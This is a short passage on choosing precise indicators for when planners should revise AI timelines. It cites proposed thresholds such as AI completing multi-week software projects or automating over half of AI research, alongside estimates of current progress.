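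The indicator has to be precise. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Greenblatt estimates that in early 2026 AI could already complete such projects about half the time if the work was easy to check, but not if it was typical company work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index stood at 26 percent in August, but it counts work that people still supervise. Unless planners specify the type of work, the success rate and who measures it, they could argue for years about whether AI has passed either threshold.
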